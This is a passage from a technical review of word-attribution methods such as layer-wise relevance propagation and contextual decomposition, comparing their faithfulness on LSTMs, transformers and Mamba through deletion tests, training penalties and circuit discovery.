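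The SST test is more convincing because it separates LRP, CD and occlusion from random removal by more than 90 points, and two ways of removing words gave similar results. It also removes at most three words, which keeps most of the sentence, though some of the drop in accuracy may still come from damage to the sentence.

Another test rewrites the text instead of shortening it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) masks the highest-ranked words and uses a second language model to fill the gaps with words that change the predicted label. The fewer words that have to be replaced, the better the attribution. This produces more natural text for SST reviews, but the result also depends on the second model's skill, because a strong model may be able to reverse a review's sentiment by filling almost any gap.

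### Results on other LSTMs

Other deletion tests do not reproduce the ranking in the table. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences where the network has to decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They masked the words in steps of 10%, from none to all, and measured the area under the performance curve, which is lower when performance falls faster.

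| Word score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Gradient, length | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient × input, average | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Occlusion is near the bottom, and the gradient's length, which did poorly in the SST test, is near the top. (The random row is a single baseline for all the architectures in the study.)

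Averaging over a word's components ranks words exactly as the usual sum does, because every embedding has the same number of components. The third row is therefore ordinary gradient × input, although Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between words. Taking the vector's length instead removes the signs, so positive and negative components cannot cancel, which improves the result by 7.5 to 12 points.

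Unsigned scores do surprisingly well here, because removing the words that support the true class should lower accuracy faster than removing influential words of both kinds. The two studies differ in their data, their networks and how much text they remove, but none of these differences obviously explains the reversal. In Du and colleagues' clause-deletion test, the plain gradient also beat gradient × input on the LSTM (0.243 against 0.199), but not on the GRU (0.272 against 0.301).

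Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address the unnatural inputs by retraining. They mask the 10% of words scored as most important throughout the dataset, train a new network on the masked texts, use it to score the remaining words, and repeat. Since each new network has been trained on masked text, the masks alone should not disrupt its predictions. Rescoring also handles redundant words. If "terrible" becomes important only once "awful" is masked, the next round can mask it too.

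The result is a percentage, which is 0 if performance falls as it does with random masking and 100 if it drops immediately to the level of fully masked text. The networks were bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer, which computes a weight for each word's output.

| Word score | SST | Longer film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 |
| Gradient × input | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 |
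| Attention weight | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 |
| Gradient, length | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 |

On sentiment tasks, gradient × input beats the gradient alone, as Arras and colleagues also found. The gradient alone does better on sentence pairs, which matches the results of Atanasova and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, and that none of these methods can be recommended in general.

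The negative values may exaggerate how bad the signed scores are. If masking based on an attribution removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any "bad" that remains reveals that the review is positive, and the retrained network can use this. The retrained network may also rely on words that the original ignored, so the result applies to an architecture and a dataset rather than to the one trained network that LRP and CD explain. Neither Madsen and colleagues nor Atanasova and colleagues tested LRP or CD.

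### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Some of these disagreements could remain even with the same network and data. Researchers often use two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the selected words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

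Suppose that "awful" and "terrible" would each add 2 to the score for "negative", but no more than 2 together, and that "slow" adds 1. The full review scores 3. Removing "awful" changes nothing, while removing "slow" lowers the score by 1, so comprehensiveness favours "slow". Keeping only "awful" leaves a score of 2, while keeping only "slow" leaves 1, so sufficiency favours "awful". (I.e. the same ordering holds if probabilities replace the scores.)

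Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures: these two and infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict the size of a change in output. They argue that the measures fill in an incomplete definition. Saying that an explanation "reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which changed inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. The explanation's purpose has to justify those choices. The paper's example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection.

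Word deletion is a reasonable way to find which word to change in a review given to an LSTM, but it can't show whether the network negated "good", because the order of two word scores doesn't reveal negation.

Reversals also occur in practice. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that need the fewest deletions to change a decision can have the worst sufficiency. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that tests can also be unfair because some attributions cause them to remove more information than others, and it corrects for the expected information loss. The SST test controls for this in a simple way by removing the same number of words for every method.

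### Comparison with logistic regression

Murdoch and colleagues validated CD's word scores without changing any inputs. They trained a logistic regression with one coefficient per word on the same reviews, and correlated its coefficients with the scores that each method extracted from the LSTM.

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
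| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

The reason for comparing LSTM scores with linear model coefficients is that people generally trust the coefficients of an accurate linear model, so good LSTM scores should be clearly related to them. By this measure, contextual decomposition (CD) does slightly better than integrated gradients on SST and slightly worse than cell decomposition on Yelp.

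Arras and colleagues objected that phrase labels ignore context, and the same objection applies to the linear model. It is a strong objection here because a method can score lower for being accurate. In the one-cell network, "good" adds 0.084 after "not" and 0.724 after "very", and LRP gives both values accurately. CD gives "good" 0.453 in both phrases, which would correlate better with the linear model's single coefficient for the word.

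Comparison with the linear model is still a reasonable first check, and Murdoch and colleagues present it as one. An LSTM that beats the linear model by only four percentage points on SST probably treats most words in a similar way, so a method whose scores had no correlation with the linear model's would be suspicious. But the differences between 0.758 and 0.724, or between 0.520 and 0.560, are too small to show which method is more faithful. The ranking also changes with the test. Gradient × input comes last here but came second to CD on long phrases that oppose the rest of the review.

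### Human rationales and untrained networks

Atanasova and colleagues used three datasets that also include rationales, the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Atanasova and colleagues measured how well the explanations agreed with these rationales by average precision, which is 1 if all the marked words rank above all the unmarked words. They then repeated the measurement with untrained LSTMs that had random weights.

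| Word score | Sentence pairs: trained | Untrained | Film reviews: trained | Untrained | Tweets: trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.697 | 0.544 |
| Gradient, length | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.710 | 0.546 |
| LIME | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.570 | 0.601 |
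| Occlusion | 0.358 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.694 | 0.578 |

A random ranking scores 0.297 on sentence pairs, 0.079 on film reviews and 0.573 on tweets. More than half of the gradient length's advantage over a random ranking is present before training on sentence pairs, and almost all of it on film reviews. An untrained network has learned nothing about the task, so this agreement with people's reasons must come from something else, perhaps the word vectors or the usual positions of the marked words.

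Atanasova and colleagues warn against treating agreement with people as faithfulness. On tweets, gradient × input agrees better with people when the LSTM is untrained than when it is trained, so such agreement can be weak evidence even of what the network learned.

Comparing trained and random weights can also test the attribution method. If the scores for a sentence barely change when the weights change, they can't be explaining the weights. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes a common version of this test for image classifiers, which adds noise to the layers and measures how much the attribution changes. Arras and colleagues mention weight randomization as a sanity check, but their comparison of LSTM methods doesn't include it.

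In the one-cell network, a randomization test on single words would wrongly suggest that CD ignores the gate's recurrent weight. Changing this weight from 6 to 0 fixes the gate at 0.5 and removes the negation, so "not good" scores +0.072 instead of −0.297. LRP's score for "good" rises from 0.084 to 0.453, but CD's scores for "not" and "good" stay at −0.381 and +0.453 because CD keeps the gate's effect out of them. The change appears only in CD's phrase score and in the interaction, which goes from −0.369 to 0.

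Passing the test proves little, since almost any calculation that uses the weights gives different results when they change. Atanasova and colleagues use a stricter measure, which checks whether networks with similar internal activations also get similar explanations. They compare networks trained from different starting points, along with untrained ones. Occlusion did best on this measure for LSTMs on all three datasets, but it did poorly in their deletion test.

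### Fifty nearly identical maps

Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, found a case where LRP's output looked acceptable but was sometimes misleading. In their news summarization network, a bidirectional LSTM reads up to 400 words of an article, and a second LSTM generates the summary one word at a time, using attention over the article. They applied signal-take-all LRP to each of the first 50 words of a summary, which gave 50 sets of relevances for the same article.

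The 50 sets were almost identical. In one example, LRP highlighted nearly the same words in the article for the summary word "the" as for "investigation", 23 words later. It did not highlight "video", although the summary was about a video of a plane crash. The attention weights changed a lot from word to word, but cutting off the relevance that flowed back through the attention layer made little difference.

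To check the relevances, Tuckey and colleagues averaged their absolute values over the 50 sets, ranked the article's words by the result, and deleted words from either end of the ranking. For the article about the crash, deleting the most relevant words reduced the summary to a repeated marker for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7% left it readable. For another article, deleting the top 7% and the bottom 7% gave summaries of similar quality, and the relevances alone did not show which article would give which result.

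The evidence is a few examples that Tuckey and colleagues judged by eye, from a network that wrote poor summaries. Similar relevances could also be partly correct, if most of the information passes from the first LSTM to the second in one block and the attention layer only adjusts it. But they still would not explain why the network wrote "investigation" rather than another word. Tuckey and colleagues used LRP to explain the full score of each word, which can include a large part that all words share. Explaining the difference between the scores of two candidate words would cancel that part, but they did not try it.

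## Using the two methods in training and in other architectures

If an attribution shows that a network relies on the wrong words, the next step is to change the network. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) did this in *Interpretations are Useful* by adding CD scores to the training objective. Other researchers applied the LSTM rules to newer networks, which also multiply one learned quantity by another.

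### Penalizing CD scores during training

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) needs someone to pick groups of inputs and say how important each one should be. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction error for example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. $S$ runs over the chosen groups, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the vector of CD scores for a group, and $e_{i,S}$ is the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes a wrong explanation. To make a network ignore a word, the user sets the word's target to zero.

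Rieger and colleagues tested this on SST by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one version, every positive review contained the word "text" and every negative one contained "video". In another, "a" and "the" each occurred in only one class, and in a third, the same was true of "she" and "he". They then measured a two-layer LSTM's accuracy on reviews without the shortcut.

| Planted words | Share of the data affected | Accuracy without CDEP | Accuracy with CDEP |
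|---|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" / "the" | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he" | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

(The last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns.)

The gains are large, but the repair seems to be incomplete. Other LSTMs trained on ordinary SST reviews reach 86% or 87%, though Rieger and colleagues don't report this figure for their own network. They also don't compare CDEP with deleting "text" and "video" before training, which anyone who knows that these words are the problem could do.

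Because of CD's rules, a penalty on single words can miss a word's effect on the output. For example, one version of the one-cell network stores "not" in a separate memory cell and uses it only to close the gate on "good". CD gives "not" a score of zero, so the penalty is also zero, even though "not" lowers the output from 0.453 to 0.084. To catch this, the user would have to penalize the phrase as well, which CDEP allows, but the user has to think of the phrase and its target. With a target of 0.453 for "not good", the penalty would be 0.369 before multiplying by $\lambda$.

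The main image experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by colour and set their target contribution to zero. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of the training data achieved most of this improvement without CDEP, with a score of 0.59.

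*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) independently retested CDEP, with less favourable results. On skin lesions, CDEP was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, at 92.3% against 93.0% on images with patches and 87.9% against 88.4% on images without them. On pictures of clothing with a planted misleading patch, CDEP raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%. But an older method, which penalizes the network's gradients at the patch, reached 89.4%, about the same as training without the patch.

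In principle, CDEP should need less computation than training on a gradient-based explanation, which requires the gradient of a gradient. CD scores come from the forward pass, so CDEP needs only ordinary backpropagation. But when the whole network was trained on handwritten digits, an epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP and 11.2 with the gradient penalty, and CDEP also used more memory. According to Rieger and colleagues, CDEP saves computation when the early layers are frozen, as in the skin experiment.

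### Attention weights as gates

A transformer processes all the words of a text together. In each attention head, the output at position $j$ is a weighted average over the positions $i$,

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{q_{kj}}},$$

where the value $v_i$ is computed from the word at position $i$, and the match score $q_{ij}$ from the words at both positions. The weight $p_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, depends on the input, and multiplies a signal. LRP therefore has the same choice to make as with $i_t g_t$ in an LSTM.

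Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated the attention weights as constants, which is the signal-take-all rule in its gradient form. They arrived at this rule by examining where gradient × input breaks conservation. In an attention head, gradient × input adds a term that depends on how the match scores vary together with the word vectors. This term is usually not zero, because the head computes its match scores from those vectors.

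The break is worse in the normalization layers, which subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. Doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient × input measures the effect of scaling the inputs, so it finds almost nothing to distribute. The exact relation is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

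where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the relevances below the layer add up to a millionth of those above it. Ali and colleagues hold the standard deviation constant as well, which restores conservation.

They tested the two changes by replacing every word in a text with an unknown-word marker, then restoring the words in order of relevance. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

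| Method | SST | Longer film reviews | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Constant standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalization layers. On the longer reviews, holding only the attention weights constant is slightly worse than plain gradient × input. The results are good evidence for the combined method, but they provide little evidence about whether signal-take-all is the right rule for attention.

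### Sending relevance into the attention weights

If the weights get no relevance, LRP can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which is the moneybag problem again. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore used the half rule for each product $p_{ij}v_i$. They justify it with the Shapley value. If the baseline is zero, the product is zero unless both factors are present, so each factor gets half.

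Relevance that reaches a weight then has to pass through the softmax. With $R_i$ for the relevance of weight $p_i$, their rule is

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R_i - p_i \sum_k R_k\Big),$$

which is gradient × input for this one layer. It does not conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. With all match scores at zero, a softmax over $N$ positions still outputs $1/N$, so part of its output is a kind of bias that no input caused.

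The LSTM's sigmoid has the same property, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(z)$ is a softmax over the two scores $z$ and 0, the rule also works on the one-cell network, where it becomes $R(z) = z\,(1-\sigma(z))\,R$. The second gate of "not good" has a relevance of 0.042 under the half rule. The original version passed this on unchanged and gave "not" positive credit for closing the gate. The new rule turns it into $-2.285 \times 0.908 \times 0.042 = -0.087$, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the gate's actual effect of −0.369. The final scores are −0.234 for "not" and +0.042 for "good", and the remaining −0.105 stays in the gates.

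To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. With LLaMA 2 on film reviews, the area was 0.12 for gradient × input, 1.72 for the rules of Ali and colleagues and 2.50 for AttnLRP. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia text, the areas were 0.18, 7.85 and 10.93, in the same order. In question answering, they checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. For Mixtral, it was in 56% of cases with gradient × input, 50% with the rules of Ali and colleagues and 96% with AttnLRP. For Flan-T5, which has fewer operations of this kind, the last two methods were nearly equal at 91% and 94%.

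### Three kinds of multiplication in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step as an LSTM does. Its core is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

$A_t$ does the job of a forget gate, $B_t$ that of an input gate and $C_t$ that of an output gate. All three depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, again looked for the places where gradient × input breaks conservation, and found three:

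- In the state update, they hold $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, so all relevance goes to the signals $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$.
- The activation function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, a number multiplied by its own gate. They hold $\sigma(x)$ constant.
- At the end of each block, the network multiplies the result of the state update by a second branch computed from the same input. Here they use the half rule.

The half rule is needed because gradient × input double-counts the product of the two branches. Once the first two changes are in place, both branches are locally proportional to the input. If they are $2x$ and $3x$, the product is $6x^2$, but gradient × input gives $12x^2$, so the rule halves the relevance. Holding one branch constant would also correct the total, but it would assign that branch no relevance. It is also somewhat arbitrary to call the second branch a gate and the other the signal,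 since the second branch isn't a sigmoid and can take values well above 1.

They compared the options with the same area between removal curves as in the AttnLRP tests:

| Method | SST | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| All changes except the constant $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| Second branch held constant instead of the half rule | 1.577 | 3.592 |
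| All changes except the half rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| All changes except the constant $\sigma(x)$ | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Full MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |

The table supports signal-take-all much more strongly than the transformer results do. Removing the rule from the state update, where Mamba most resembles an LSTM, eliminates nearly all of the improvement on images and most of it on text. The table also suggests that one network can need different rules for different products.

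### Which rule works better depends on the model

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. It uses each rule to explain the difference between the two verbs' scores, as Hao did for LSTMs. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, a different kind of method, adds up what each layer contributes to the final score.

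| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient, length | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP is well ahead on Llama, but it is behind both ALTI-Logit and signal-take-all on GPT-2. The two LRP variants rank in the same order on larger versions of the three models. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. Signal-take-all beat the half rule by a wide margin on standard LSTMs, but the results for transformers are less clear. Arras and colleagues suggest running the test on xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, which could show whether the earlier LSTM result still holds.

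Other objections are theoretical. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. For example, the half rule applied to $(ab)c$ gives $a$ and $b$ a quarter each and $c$ a half, but applied to $a(bc)$ it gives the half to $a$. Signal-take-all avoids this problem only if everyone agrees on which factor is the signal. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers break conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each word's position.

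### CD for finding circuits

CD has also been applied to transformers, but for a different purpose, which is to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network, such as a few attention heads, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its value on another input and measures how the prediction changes. ACDC automates this but can take hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the changes from gradients.

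Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, replaced the patching with CD. The phrase's role goes to whatever is unusual about one head's output on the current input. If $a(s)$ is the output of head $s$ and $\mu(s)$ its average over a set of comparison texts, the starting point is

$$\beta_s = a(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s).$$

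For the sentence about Mary and John, the comparison texts have random names in place of the original ones, so $\beta_s$ contains what the head does because of these particular names. The search then works backward from the output:

1. For every head, carry $\beta_s$ and $\gamma_s$ forward through the later layers to the target, which is at first the model's output.
2. Keep the heads with the highest relevance. When the target is another head, relevance is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$ at that head.
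3. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
4. Make the heads just found the new targets, and repeat until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

Linear layers use the CD rule that splits the bias proportionally between $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In an attention layer, $\beta$ gets the softmax of its own match scores multiplied by its own values, and $\gamma$ gets everything else. This is close to the original LSTM convention and has the same drawback. Suppose $\beta$ is the output of a head that writes to only one of ten positions, and a later head at another position puts 0.9 of its attention on that one. The match scores due to $\beta$ alone are all zero, so their softmax gives each position 0.1, and only a ninth of the content that passed through counts as $\beta$. Jumelet and colleagues changed the LSTM rule for this reason.

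Hsu and colleagues evaluated the method on three behaviours for which other researchers had found circuits by hand: choosing a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and completing documentation for Python code. The area under the ROC curve for recovering the heads in those circuits averaged 97% across the three, and the search took seconds. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on the first two tasks. ACDC took a long time to run and was no more accurate than the others. The method was particularly good at finding heads that work against the correct answer, which makes sense because the ratio in step 2 has no sign.

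A circuit can match one found by hand and still be wrong, so they also checked how much of the model's performance remains when only the chosen heads are active. CD needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model on all three tasks, though the circuits found by hand did better than either at the same size. The CD circuits were also more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained about 60% of the model. The abstract describes them as 80% more faithful than random circuits, which is a different claim.

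The averages for all three tasks come from specially altered texts, although Hsu and colleagues write that the method needs no manually crafted examples. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) treats this reliance on altered texts as a limitation and adapts the method to work without them. It uses the resulting circuits to choose which parts of a model to retrain for languages with little training data.

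LRP can serve the same purpose. *RelP* (2025) estimates the effects of activation patching from relevances instead of gradients. Across eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters, its estimates were closer to the true effects than the gradient-based ones, particularly for the feed-forward layers and the running sum that connects the layers.

### Business processes and time series

LSTM attributions are also useful for sequences that aren't text. *XNAP* (2020) applies signal-take-all LRP to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process from the activities so far. LRP scores each earlier activity by how much it contributed to the prediction.

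The moneybag problem is a particular risk here, because early events in a process often matter by changing what later ones mean. Suppose large insurance claims need a second approval, and an LSTM uses the claim's size only to open a gate when the first approval arrives. The size would then get no relevance, and an employee who asked why the system expects a second approval would get the wrong answer.

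The newer rules have also been applied to transformers for time-series forecasting. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes the gradient form of AttnLRP for many forecasts, then averages the absolute values to score how strongly the forecasts depend on each past input. Averaging turns explanations of single predictions into a description of the whole model. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so an input that always raises the forecast can get the same score as one that raises it half the time and lowers it the other half.
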